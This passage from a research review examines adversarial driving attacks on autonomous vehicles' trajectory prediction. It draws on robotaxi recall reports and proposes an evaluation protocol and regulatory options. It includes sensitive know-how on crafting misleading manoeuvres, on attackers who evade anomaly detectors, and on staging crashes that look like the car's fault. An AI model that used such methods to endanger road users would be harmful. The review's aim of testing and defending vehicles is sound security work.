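Memory also cannot fully explain the results. One car showed no memory of stop signs and still resisted every attack on its stop-sign function, while the car that the attacks fooled did remember them. Wang and colleagues call memory only "one potential major factor". Differences between the public detection models and the cars' own software may matter as much.

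### How far this carries over to prediction

A car can safely keep a sign in memory because signs don't move, but its prediction module has to keep replacing its forecasts because another driver's intention can change within a second. The module's memory is mainly the few seconds of movement it receives as input. The planner may add to this memory by waiting for several similar forecasts before it reacts.

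The number of false forecasts a planner needs before it brakes could determine whether a false cut-in is more like faking a sign or hiding one. Suppose an attack lasts six forecasts, half a second apart, and each has an independent 30% chance of showing a false cut-in. A planner that brakes at the first one would brake in 88% of attacks, compared with 8% for a planner that waits for three in a row. Successive forecasts share most of their input, so they are not actually independent, and the true difference is probably smaller.

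A planner that waits for the third forecast would also respond later to a real cut-in, unless an independent collision check, like those some companies document, intervened. The third forecast comes one second after the first, and a car at 20 m/s travels 20 m in that time.

An attack that hides a real lane change has to keep the forecast wrong long enough to affect how the self-driving car responds, just as an attack that hides a sign has to keep it hidden long enough. But even if the forecast is wrong, the other car's measured position shows the lane change as it crosses the lane marking. The danger is that the self-driving car reacts late, as with the 2.5-second delay in the 2022 study.

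In *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of 121 papers, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) state as a general rule that a sensor attack affects prediction only if the error reliably reaches the prediction module in every frame, though tracking can fill in some gaps. This seems too strict for a single forecast, because Lou and colleagues found that one false measurement of a car's latest position could redirect the forecast. The rule is more plausible as a condition for a lasting change in how the self-driving car drives. Zhang, Luo and colleagues based it on judgement, not on a measured threshold.

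The drop from 51.6% to 6.67% does not necessarily apply to attacks on prediction. The sign attacks use a printed pattern to confuse a camera network, whereas an adversarial trajectory is a real movement. Robotaxis also have different sensors and checks from the driver-assistance features in this study.

Attacks probably also become less effective on commercial cars whose software they were not designed for. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the collision rate fell from 64% to 26% when they switched to another predictor, and the 2022 attacks also became much weaker on predictors for which they had not been designed. A commercial car's software is likely to differ from the public models at least as much as those models differ from one another. However, the vulnerable stop-sign function shows the danger of relying on this difference for protection. Even if an attack has a low average success rate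 across products, an attacker may be able to find one on which it works every time.

### Hostile driving against commercial vehicles

Nobody seems to have published a test of adversarial driving against a commercial automated vehicle, though companies may have run such tests on closed tracks. Outside researchers can buy or rent a car with driver assistance, as Wang and colleagues' study shows, but they would probably need a robotaxi company's cooperation to test its vehicles safely. Published hardware tests tend to use simpler vehicles. The model-size cars in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026), for example, follow a road by camera and do not forecast other traffic.

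The closest academic work on hostile driving is *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). Its program, Acero, searches in simulation for manoeuvres that look innocent but make a self-driving car break a safety rule, for example by hitting a pedestrian or another vehicle. Seven constraints stop the attacker from breaking traffic law or getting hurt, which rules out ramming the other car. The search targets the behaviour of the whole vehicle, so an attack can succeed even when the car's forecasts are correct.

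*Discovering Adversarial Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicle*, a poster by Song, Ozmen and colleagues on the same project, cites a real case in which another driver's behaviour caused Tesla's Autopilot to steer off the road until the person at the wheel intervened. The researchers write that the behaviour could be called aggressive or inconsiderate but did not look intentionally malicious. The case shows that a commercial system can react badly to another driver, but we cannot tell whether prediction was at fault without a record of the car's forecasts.

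## Prediction failures and hostile behaviour on public roads

Robotaxis have crashed on American streets after wrongly predicting what another vehicle would do, and their makers have explained several of these crashes to NHTSA. There is no sign in those reports that anyone was trying to mislead the cars. The crashes still provide evidence unavailable from laboratory tests, because they involved complete vehicles in live traffic, with the companies' own software and whatever safety checks were active.

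Most of the details come from recall reports. The companies own the cars, so a recall here means a software update, which they have often installed before filing the report.

### Crashes that followed a wrong forecast

On 3 June 2022, a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, was turning left at a junction in San Francisco. An oncoming car was approaching at about 40 mph, against a limit of 25 mph, in a lane for buses and right turns. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the software predicted that this car would turn right, into the Cruise's path. The Cruise braked hard and stopped in the junction. The other driver then left the turning lane, went straight on and hit the Cruise's right rear side. NBC San Diego reported minor injuries.

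A safety feature called the reflexive planner, designed to avoid severe frontal collisions, braked the car. It seems to have relied on the same wrong forecast that the other car would turn right, so this extra layer of protection did not correct the error. The police considered the other driver mostly at fault. Cruise suspended left turns of this kind, then updated all 80 affected cars on 6 July. It concluded that the new software would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash.

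In Cruise's next case, on 23 March 2023, an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible connection, pulled out from a stop in front of a Cruise car and then slowed. The bus's rear section hid the front one. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow it, even though the rear was visibly slowing. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to Cruise's *Why we do AV recalls*. The company updated its 300 cars two days later.

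The delay may have been short. If the bus had stopped and the Cruise car was approaching at 10 m/s and braking at 5 m/s², it needed 10 m to stop. It hit the bus at 10 mph (4.5 m/s), so it would have started braking about 8 m away, and braking 0.2 seconds earlier would have prevented the crash. The 2022 attack that hid a real lane change caused a much longer delay of 2.5 seconds. An independent check on following distance should also have limited the damage, but Cruise's report does not mention one.

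In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, a tow truck was driving straight along a central turning lane, pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The pickup stuck out into the next lane, where a Waymo ran into it from behind. The tow truck driver carried on, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes both collisions as low-speed and without injuries. Waymo (2024) attributes the wrong forecast to the two vehicles being persistently oriented in different directions, but does not explain where the software expected the pickup to go. The company began updating its 444 cars nine days after the crashes and finished on 12 January.

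The case most like a benchmark attack happened in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. A car crept out of a driveway towards the lane of an empty Zoox robotaxi, then stopped. The robotaxi's software had made an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the lane, according to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025). Zoox said in Fox Business' *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software update after Las Vegas crash* that the robotaxi slowed and steered right, presumably to pass behind the other car. It braked hard but still hit the stopped car. Nobody was hurt. Zoox paused its driverless service and had updated all 270 affected vehicles by 17 April.

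The robotaxi reacted to a movement into its lane that never happened, as in a false cut-in. But the harm came from steering, while the attack studies mostly report braking. Zoox found that the problem occurred only above 40 mph, which fits the fact that a faster car has less time to recover from a wrong forecast.

The recalls from 2026 are harder to connect to prediction. Avride, whose cars carry Uber passengers in Dallas, recalled 223 cars that could move into an adjacent lane without leaving enough room for a vehicle already there (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059*, 2026). The company attributes the problem to inaccurate sideways manoeuvres made "with high confidence", which could mean a wrong forecast, a missed vehicle or a bad plan. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the investigation that preceded the recall, lists 16 crashes and one alleged minor injury, and describes cars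 that failed to slow for vehicles entering their lane. Wrong forecasts may have contributed to some of these crashes, but neither document identifies a forecasting error.

Wrong forecasts are only one of many reasons why these cars drive badly, as other recent recalls show. Waymo recalled cars over flooded lanes (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026) and freeway construction zones (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). In November 2026 it issued another recall over closed freeway lanes and junctions where officers direct traffic, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) concerns heavy smoke. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) lists 62 needless crossings of lane lines, with causes including sudden changes of route and double-parked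 vehicles that the software had mislabelled.

### Would a detector or a benchmark have given warning?

The makers have not published the recorded movements, so any answer is a judgement based on their descriptions.

| Crash | The other vehicle's movement | Would a detector of odd movement have flagged it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, left turn | Speeding in a turning lane, then a sudden change of path | Perhaps for the speed; the change of path came too late to help |
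| Cruise, bus | Pulling out from a stop, then stopping | Probably not |
| Waymo, pickup | Steady, but backwards and at an angle | Probably, if it compared heading with direction of travel |
| Zoox, driveway | Creeping forward, then stopping | Probably not |

Cruise's chief executive called the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable" (Claims Journal, 2023), and cars creep out of driveways every day. So in two of the four crashes, a movement that no sensible detector would flag was enough to produce a dangerous forecast. This weakens the argument that misleading movements matter little because a car would detect them. These cases do not show how often ordinary movements have this effect, since they are on record only because they ended in crashes.

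The pickup case shows that the type of detector matters. A threshold on acceleration would probably have missed the pickup, since a tow truck can pull a vehicle backwards smoothly. A check that compared the direction the pickup faced with the direction it moved could have flagged it continuously, and the car could sensibly have responded by keeping well clear. A flag might not have helped in the left-turn crash, because a cautious car might respond to a speeding driver by braking, and braking left the Cruise in the other driver's way.

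Measuring ADE under attack would probably not have revealed the risk of the bus or pickup crashes either. The benchmark attacks make small changes to ordinary paths and do not include cases such as a half-hidden bus or a pickup towed backwards. The bus failure depended on how the software combined two sections of one vehicle. A test that represents every vehicle as a single series of positions cannot reveal that kind of failure.

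A benchmark could more plausibly have exposed the Zoox failure, because a small change in a creeping car's speed might switch the forecast from stopping to going. But the minFDE could still look excellent if the software gave the car even a small probability of stopping. The brier-minFDE would help only a little, because its penalty for misplaced confidence cannot exceed 1, however far the most probable path is from the true one. Scoring only the most probable path, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2022, would have shown the problem clearly.

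The left-turn forecast was arguably good until the other driver changed course. Making the predictor more robust to small changes in past positions would not have helped it anticipate that move. A planner that also accounted for the less likely path might have avoided stopping in the junction. However, Cruise listed better prediction among the changes in its new software, so it evidently thought forecasts in such situations could improve.

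### Rare accidents and deliberate repetition

Cruise reported one such crash in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across traffic. Because that is a single event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 22,000 turns to one in 4.9 million.

Even a precise figure would show only how likely a car is to meet such a driver by chance, and an attacker could try to create those circumstances on purpose. A good accident record therefore cannot replace a test of robustness to attack.

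Two human drivers might react differently to the same strange vehicle, but two robotaxis with the same software are likely to make the same mistake, as happened within minutes in the Phoenix crashes. A movement that misleads one car in a fleet may therefore mislead the others until the company changes the software. The time from the crash to the completed update was two days for the bus, nine for the driveway, 32 for the pickup and 33 for the left turn. Cruise and Zoox also restricted their services while they worked on the left-turn and driveway problems, which would limit an attacker's opportunities.

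### Hard braking and the vehicle behind

Attack studies in simulation often report needless hard braking, and on real roads such braking has injured people. In April 2024, motorcyclists ran into the back of two Zoox test cars within four days. Both cars were driving themselves with a safety driver on board. Zoox told NHTSA that its car in Las Vegas braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside, just as a motorcyclist behind was accelerating, apparently to overtake. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly and crossed behind the car from left to right, and the software wrongly predicted a collision and braked. The crashes injured the motorcyclists (Claims Journal, 2025), and the resulting recall covered 258 vehicles (NHTSA, 2025).

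The San Francisco crash includes most of the steps that a braking attack would need. A motorcyclist made a quick movement that is common for motorcyclists, the software wrongly predicted a collision, the car braked, and someone hit it. The motorcyclist whose movement triggered the braking was the one hurt, whereas in the attack studies the misleading vehicle is usually beside or ahead of the car and whoever is following is at risk.

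Cruise had a similar problem on a larger scale. NHTSA opened an investigation in December 2022 after three rear-end collisions in which a Cruise vehicle braked hard as another road user approached quickly from behind. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the investigation, covers 7,632 hard-braking events and concludes that Cruise vehicles contributed to ten crashes. None of the ten was fatal, but four caused an injury, each involving a vulnerable road user (someone without a car's protection, such as a cyclist).

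That is about one crash for every 760 hard-braking events, but the ratio is a poor estimate of the danger of a needless stop:

- NHTSA selected the events by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, whether or not the braking was appropriate, so many of them may have been correct responses to real hazards.
- The totals imply that only four of the ten crashes were among the 7,626 events in Cruise's own data, so the two counts do not fit together neatly.
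- NHTSA does not state that all ten were rear-end crashes.
- An attacker could choose a moment when someone was following closely.

The figures also cannot show how often automated vehicles in general are struck from behind, because NHTSA's summary gives neither the number of rear-end crashes nor the distance driven. Cruise told the agency that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do, but Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) omits the numbers behind this comparison.

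The severity of the crashes seems to have depended heavily on who was nearby. Six of the ten Cruise crashes injured nobody, while both Zoox crashes involved motorcycles and caused injuries. Twelve crashes are too few to give a reliable injury rate, so this pattern needs checking against larger datasets.

A rear-end crash can happen without a wrong forecast. Cruise lists three possible causes of unexpected braking by its cars: a wrong forecast for a road user close behind, less precise sensing at very short range, and a mistaken reaction to something ahead. It identified eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that might be related to this braking, but did not say which cause applied to each. Counting all eight as prediction failures could make an estimate several times too high.

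### People who set out to harm or obstruct the cars

Some people have attacked driverless cars openly. In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco vandalised a Waymo and set it on fire with a firework. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error* (2024) describes this as the most destructive attack until then.

Such acts show that some people want to interfere with self-driving cars, but not that they would do so by misleading the prediction module. Burning a car requires no knowledge of its software. Blocking a robotaxi by standing in front of it doesn't require misleading the prediction module either, because the car stops when it correctly detects that the way is blocked. These easier methods may make an adversarial trajectory less attractive to someone who wants to damage or delay the car, but it might appeal more to an attacker who wanted to cause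 a crash that looked like the car's own fault.

None of the recall reports on wrong forecasts or hard braking describes a road user who meant to deceive the car. The other driver in Cruise's left-turn crash was reckless, but nothing in the report suggests that the Cruise was a target. Inconsiderate driving reportedly made a Tesla on Autopilot steer off the road, but nothing in that report suggests that the Tesla was a target either.

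But the reports would not necessarily show whether another driver meant to deceive the software, because they cover what the software did and how the company fixed it, and contain little about the other driver's motives. A car that creeps out of a driveway and stops looks the same whether its driver is being careful or testing how a robotaxi reacts.

### How little an absence of recorded attacks can show

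Suppose that people have made $N$ attempts to mislead robotaxis by their driving, that each attempt has a probability $p$ of causing a crash, and that investigators recognise and record a fraction $q$ of those crashes as attacks. If the attempts are independent, the probability that no attack appears on record is

$$(1-pq)^N .$$

An empty record rules out a value of $p$ at the usual 95% confidence level only if that value would make this probability less than 5%. The table shows the highest success rate that remains possible.

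| Attempts made | If investigators recognise every successful attack | If they recognise one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | No limit |
| 10 | 26% | No limit |
| 100 | 3% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3% |

Nobody knows how many such attacks have been attempted. A thousand failed attempts would be strong evidence that they rarely work, but if there have been almost no attempts, the lack of recorded successes is compatible with attacks that would succeed every time. That lack may still be mildly reassuring about how many people are trying, though not about how well the cars would cope.

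Investigators probably recognise only a small share of deliberate attacks. After a crash, a software fault would be the obvious explanation, since the car did make a mistake. The company would have to examine the other vehicle's movement closely, and perhaps find the same vehicle in several incidents, before it had much reason to suspect intent.

Publication also depends on the companies and on pressure from the regulator. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) records that NHTSA suggested a recall notice as the right way to tell the public about the left-turn crash, and that Cruise agreed in deference to the agency. In 2024 Cruise filed its hard-braking recall at NHTSA's request, though it disagreed with the agency's conclusion. Zoox told NHTSA that, in its preliminary view, neither of its two braking problems was a defect. It filed more than ten months after the crashes, when it had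 already updated the software.

The companies sometimes disclose incidents without being pressed to. Zoox describes its report on the driveway crash as voluntary, and Waymo's safety board decided that two minor contacts with a towed pickup warranted a filing. It would therefore be wrong to assume that the companies are hiding a series of attacks. But they have considerable freedom in how they describe the cause of an incident, as Avride's wording shows.

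The published reports on the four forecasting crashes also leave out the other vehicle's recorded track, the forecast paths and the weights for those paths. Without these data, outside researchers cannot compare the crashes directly with the benchmarks. They cannot calculate the ADE for any of the crashes, run an anomaly detector on the other vehicle's movement beforehand, or test how much that movement would have had to change for the forecast to be correct.

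## How an evaluation could measure safety under attack

The crash record cannot show how a self-driving car would cope with driving meant to mislead it, so researchers would have to test this. The test would need to cover all five conditions for harm, because a ranking based on wrong forecasts alone can place less safe systems above safer ones.

### An invented example

Suppose researchers test two predictors, A and B, in the same car. All the figures in the table are invented.

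| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that fool the predictor | 60% | 30% |
| Share of those that the detector catches | 88% | 20% |
| Attacks that fool the predictor and escape the detector | 7.2% | 24% |
| Share of those to which the planner reacts dangerously | 30% | 30% |
| Attacks that lead to dangerous driving | 2.2% | 7.2% |

B would score twice as robust as A on a benchmark based only on forecasts, but the car drives dangerously more than three times as often with B. This could happen if A failed only on jerky movements, while B failed on smooth ones.

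Da and colleagues set out formally what a good score for predictors should do. If $M$ is a predictor's score and $\bar R$ is the average quality of driving with that predictor, then

$$M(P_1)>M(P_2)\;\Rightarrow\;\bar R(P_1)\ge\bar R(P_2).$$

The predictor with the better score should never lead to worse driving. This condition was meant for ordinary driving, but it makes as much sense under attack, and the benchmark in the example fails it.

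The general calculation is

$$P=f\,\big[(1-c)\,d+c\,r\big],$$

where $f$ is the share of attacks that fool the predictor and $c$ is the share of those that the detector catches. The planner reacts dangerously to a share $d$ of the attacks that escape the detector, and the car's response to a flag is itself dangerous in a share $r$ of the attacks caught.

The example assumes that $r$ is zero, but it may be much higher if the car brakes hard at every flag. Once $r$ exceeds about 11%, A becomes the more dangerous predictor, because the detector flags so many of the attacks on A.

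The ranking also depends on the detector's false positive rate. The 88% comes from Zhang and colleagues' threshold detector, which had a false positive rate of 27%. At a rate of 1%, by the earlier rough estimate, it would catch only about 30% of attacks. A would then fail in 12.6% of attacks, while B would fail in at most 9%, even if the detector caught none of the attacks on it. In that case, the benchmark would be right to rank B above A.

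Researchers also have to measure the detector's and planner's rates on the attacks that got past the earlier stages, so they cannot multiply averages from separate studies. Suppose that 60% of attacks fool a predictor and a detector flags 50% of all attacks. If being flagged were unrelated to fooling the predictor, 30% of attacks would fool the predictor and go undetected. But the figure could be as low as 10%, if the detector flagged only attacks that fooled the predictor, or as high as 50%, if it flagged every attack that didn't.

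The example leaves out the first and last conditions by assuming that a driver could carry out the attacks on A and B equally well, and that a dangerous reaction is equally likely to hurt someone in both cases. It also assumes that the attackers ignore the detector. If they adapted so that their attacks still fooled A 60% of the time but the detector caught only 20% of the successful ones, A would fail in 14.4% of attacks.

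Researchers would also need about 270 attacks on each predictor to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between 2.2% and 7.2%. Zhang and colleagues used 100 scenes per dataset.

A protocol that measures these quantities could have eight steps.

### 1. State who the attacker is and what they know

Hagenus and colleagues argue that a reliable test needs an attack model, a precise definition of the attacks a predictor should withstand. For hostile driving, the attack model should specify how many vehicles attack, where they are, and how far and for how long they may deviate from normal paths. It should also state whether the attacker wants the car to brake needlessly or react too late, what the attacker knows about the predictor, planner and detector, and how many trial runs the attacker gets.

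Two-thirds of the attacks that Shen and colleagues reviewed assumed full knowledge of the system, and only 9.3% assumed no knowledge of its internals. An outsider attacking a commercial car is more likely to compute the attack on a public model and hope that it also works on the car. Wang and colleagues took this approach in their tests of traffic sign recognition.

A real attacker may differ from any single attacker chosen for an evaluation. Reporting results for at least two attackers, one with full knowledge and one with access only to public models, would show how much the car's safety depends on secrecy.

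The researchers should also show that each attack works on the model it was designed for. Otherwise, an attack may fail on another system only because they copied it badly. Wang and colleagues checked this before testing commercial cars. Their versions of three published attacks succeeded in 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of cases on public models, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers.

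### 2. Use movements that survive steering error

The test should repeat each movement many times with realistic errors in steering, speed and timing, and count how often it still misleads the predictor. If a movement misleads the predictor when executed exactly as planned, but in only 15 of 100 imperfect repetitions, its success rate is 15%.

An evaluation also needs to limit acceleration and steering, because simple filters could detect the extreme control actions that Schumann and colleagues found in earlier attacks. They conclude that judging robustness requires considering how much an attack changes a path and whether a car could drive the changed path, as well as forecast errors and collision rates.

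It is hard to know how much driving error to assume for the attacker. A human driver will follow the planned path less accurately than software will. Researchers could measure the error of both on a test track and report the attack's success rate for each. The search for harmful movements should also allow for this error from the start, because an attack designed for perfect driving may fail where a slightly different one would have worked.

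### 3. Run a detector at a stated false-alarm rate

Researchers should set the detector's threshold on normal traffic and leave it unchanged when they test the attacks. If they report the share of attacks caught at several false positive rates, such as 1%, 0.1% and 0.004%, readers can choose the rate that fits their assumptions. At 0.004%, the car in the earlier example, which had 20 vehicles in view, would have about one false alarm an hour.

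Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.004% would take about 75,000 independent checks without a false alarm. The car in this example makes that many checks in just over three hours, but a convincing test would need far more driving, because repeated checks of the same driver are not independent and three hours cover only a few kinds of road.

Evaluators should report what the detector examines. It could check the forecasts for physically impossible motion, but this might miss many errors. When Mohan and colleagues attacked their models, the false paths often remained physically smooth while leaving the lane or overshooting the exit of a turn. Their models forecast the test car's own path, so researchers still need to check whether the pattern holds for forecasts of other vehicles.

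The simulated car also has to respond to each flag from the detector as a real car would, since that response can decide which predictor is safer. Researchers should run the whole test without a detector too, because no company is known to have documented one of this kind.

### 4. Include attackers who know about the detector

A test that leaves out attackers who take the detector into account measures only how well the detector works against attackers who are unaware of it. Of the eight papers with defences that Shen and colleagues reviewed, only three tested the defence against an attacker who took it into account. None of the eight was about prediction.

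Such an attack may be tuned to one known detector. For example, a movement that keeps acceleration even might escape a threshold on acceleration but be obvious to a program that compares the vehicle's path with the lane. Researchers could use several types of detector and tell the attacker about only some of them. If the attack also escapes the hidden detectors, keeping a detector secret gives little protection. If it escapes only the known ones, secrecy helps until someone learns how the hidden ones work.

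Developers can tune a detector to known attacks in the same way, so the test needs some attacks that they have not seen.

### 5. Let the traffic react

In the test, the self-driving car should act on its forecasts, and the other drivers should respond to what it does. Otherwise, the test misses the dynamics gap and may count a rear-end collision that any attentive driver would have avoided.

Each scene should be run three times from the same starting point: with no attack, with a random movement of the same size as the attack's, and with the movement the attack computes. The first run shows how often the car drives badly without an attack. Comparing the second and third shows whether any unusual movement of that size would have had the same effect as the computed one.

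Simulated drivers are only models of people, and the result can depend heavily on how they behave. Suppose a self-driving car and a car 20 m behind it are both travelling at 20 m/s. The self-driving car brakes, and the driver behind then brakes equally hard. The cars collide if that driver takes more than one second to react. A test would therefore record no collisions if every simulated driver reacted in 0.8 seconds, but a collision every time if they all took 1.2 seconds. Researchers should use a realistic range of reaction times and following distances and show how the result changes.

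The attacker should also be able to react. Comparing it with an attacker that follows a fixed path would show how much difference reacting makes.

### 6. Score the driving as well as the forecast

It seems essential to measure the car's smallest distance to any other road user, its hardest braking, and the number of collisions. Each covers something the others miss. For example, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² on an empty road has no collision and stays far from everyone, but it would have endangered a driver behind it if there had been one.

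Distance alone can mislead, because passing one metre from a parked car is normal at walking pace but may not be at 20 m/s. Time to collision accounts for speed by dividing the gap by the speed at which it is closing. A 10 m gap closing at 5 m/s gives a time to collision of two seconds.

Researchers should also report jerk and travel time, as Da and colleagues did. Travel time matters because a car could avoid most collisions by stopping whenever its predictions are uncertain. They should publish each measure separately, since a combined score can hide a serious weakness behind good results elsewhere. They should also publish the full range of values, because any threshold for "dangerous" braking or distance will be partly arbitrary.

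ADE is still useful for finding the cause of a failure. If it rises but the car drives as before, the planner has probably tolerated the error. If the car drives dangerously although the forecasts have hardly changed, the planner may be the cause. To distinguish predictor failures from planner failures more reliably, researchers can repeat the run and give the planner the attacker's actual future path. If the car still crashes, a better predictor would probably not have helped.

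### 7. Compare the attacks with natural hard cases

A car that fails under attack may also fail in traffic that is difficult without an attacker. The survey by Hagenus and colleagues describes tests on parts of a dataset chosen by danger, type of movement or location. Researchers can identify dangerous scenes by the time between successive vehicles, the time to collision, or the braking needed to avoid a crash.

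If a predictor does almost as badly in naturally difficult scenes as it does under attack, the attack has revealed a general weakness that matters even if nobody ever attacks the car. If the predictor handles those scenes well and fails only under attack, the problem is mainly one of security, and its importance depends on whether anyone is likely to attack the car.

The same scenes are a demanding test for the detector. A detector that flags most of them is recognising difficult driving rather than attacks, and would raise false alarms when normal driving matters most.

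Recordings contain few dangerous events, so this comparison needs a lot of data. Researchers also have to select the hard cases without using the predictor's own errors. Otherwise, the predictor is certain to do badly in them, and the comparison with the attacks means little.

### 8. Confirm a sample on a real car

Finally, researchers should repeat some of the runs on a closed track, with a real car or a soft target making the misleading movement. They should randomly pick some runs in which the simulated car drove dangerously and some in which it drove safely. If they repeated only the dangerous runs, they would learn whether the simulator exaggerates danger but not whether it misses it.

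A track test of this size can check the simulator but cannot measure the failure rate. If predictor B fails in 7.2% of attacks, 20 attacks chosen at random would produce only one or two failures. If ten supposedly safe runs all went well, up to 26% of such runs could still be dangerous, at the 95% confidence level.

### Realism, cost and secrecy

The evidence that simulators are realistic enough for this purpose is limited. Shen and colleagues compared the detection of an altered stop sign in 20 real drives with its detection in a simulator. The average correlation was 0.75 and the lowest was 0.62, which they consider sufficient for that type of attack. But even a perfect correlation would not show that the simulator is accurate, because the simulated detection rates could always be half the real ones. The comparison also covered only a camera detecting a sign, so it provides no evidence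 about whether simulated drivers react like real ones.

An attack on prediction is easier to simulate in one way, because the predictor mainly needs positions and a map, so the simulator does not have to reproduce every detail of an image. The hard part is simulating human behaviour, which the stop-sign test did not require.

Cost is a serious obstacle only for the last step, which needs a research car. The other steps need recordings, a simulator and computing time. Researchers could reduce the computing time by running a quick forecast test first and prioritizing the attacks that cause large forecast errors for simulation. They should also simulate a random sample of the rest, because some attacks that cause small errors are dangerous too.

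The secrecy of commercial systems is a harder problem. Academic researchers cannot include a company's private checks in their tests, and results from academic models have been a poor guide to commercial products. Researchers can at least run the test with and without an independent collision check to get a range of results. They can also learn about a commercial system by experimenting from outside the car, as Wang and colleagues did when they discovered the memory for traffic signs.

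A company could run the full protocol itself and publish the results without explaining how its checks work. The public would then have to trust the company, unless an auditor or regulator supervised the test. Vehicle cybersecurity has a precedent for giving regulators access to such details. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires manufacturers to give the approval authority enough information to do its own checks, even if the information is a trade secret, and the authority must keep it confidential.

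### Shared test platforms

Shen and colleagues proposed a shared platform called PASS in 2022, partly because results are comparable only if researchers use the same scenes and calculate scores the same way. PASS connects driving software, such as Apollo or Autoware, to a simulator. Researchers can add objects to the scene, alter the sensor data or replace parts of the software, and the platform measures errors in individual modules and effects on driving, such as collisions. It is designed mainly for simulation, but researchers can also use real cars to check the simulator and to run tests that are easy to set up safely.

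PASS would need additions for the protocol above. It does not support attacks by a hostile driver, although its scene descriptions already specify other vehicles. Shen and colleagues explain how researchers could test prediction separately from perception. Researchers would assume that the car detects and tracks the attacker correctly, and require the attacker's vehicle to have a consistent type, an unbroken track and a reasonable speed.

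The best evidence that people have used PASS is a hacking contest held alongside the security conference DEF CON, where more than 100 teams attempted challenges built on an early version of it. All five winning teams found it helpful, but two suggested offering it as an online service because it needed powerful hardware. People outside the project could therefore work with PASS, but the contest doesn't show that it has become a research standard. The later studies of attacks on prediction seem to have mostly used their own set-ups.

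Other platforms cover parts of the task. *STEP* compares predictors under the same conditions, and Geng and colleagues test end-to-end driving models among hostile vehicles. Neither seems to combine a detector run at a stated false-alarm rate, attackers who know about the detector, and a test on a real car.

Sharing code would help even without a common platform. Shen and colleagues found that only seven of 34 papers from security conferences came with public code, compared with more than half of those from computer vision and machine learning conferences. Some of the security papers used special hardware, which is harder to share.

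### What rules and standards require

No current rule or standard seems to require a test of trajectory prediction under attack. Several require manufacturers to study risks, which could involve such a test, but largely let them decide which risks matter.

Among security rules, UN Regulation 155 comes closest to such an evaluation. It requires manufacturers to assess the risks to a vehicle type, protect it and test whether the protection works. But it defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to "electrical or electronic components". Its list of threats includes radio messages that create fake vehicles and a magnet that tampers with a sensor, but not a real vehicle that drives in a misleading way.

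The risk assessment must also cover "any other relevant risk", so a manufacturer could include hostile driving. If the manufacturer leaves it out, the approval authority is unlikely to test for it, because the authority's tests check whether the vehicle has the security measures the manufacturer documented. The UK's approval body, the Vehicle Certification Agency, describes the regulation as audit-based in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*.

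The regulation also requires manufacturers to record data for analysing attempted attacks and to report to the authority at least once a year. If regulators counted driving that misleads a car's predictions as an attack, these records and reports could provide some of the evidence that public crash reports lack.

The UN's newer rules concern the safety of automated driving in general. Its vehicle regulation forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026). They consist of UN Regulation 185, under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and a Global Technical Regulation, which countries can incorporate into their own law. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, and their test environments, including simulators, must meet strict credibility criteria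 (UN News, 2026).

The central requirement of the draft Global Technical Regulation is a safety case. The law firm Sidley writes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft set general requirements, such as that the system's driving must not cause a collision, but no numerical ones. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. A compulsory attack test with a fixed pass mark would not fit this approach. But authorities can request additional tests, according to Sidley, so they could ask for an attack test in a particular case.

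Whether they would may depend on what they consider foreseeable. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the standard as that of a competent human driver who prevents "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" deaths and injuries. Aggressive cut-ins are clearly foreseeable. A regulator could argue that computed movements are too, because researchers have published them since 2022. A manufacturer might reply that nobody is known to have used one on a public road.

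Manufacturers could also reasonably disagree about whether to report a misleading movement as a cybersecurity threat. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal under which they would report any such threat identified to a safety-relevant electronic control unit, one of the car's onboard computers. A misleading movement can make one of these computers produce a wrong forecast without tampering with it.

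GlobalAutoRegs lists a meeting to continue the UN work in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. The agenda includes end-to-end systems and assessments that compare automated driving with a competent and careful driver. Delegates could propose tests of hostile driving under either topic.

National and regional rules do not clearly go further:

- The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, combine performance requirements and tests with documents from the manufacturer. The documents must show that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios.
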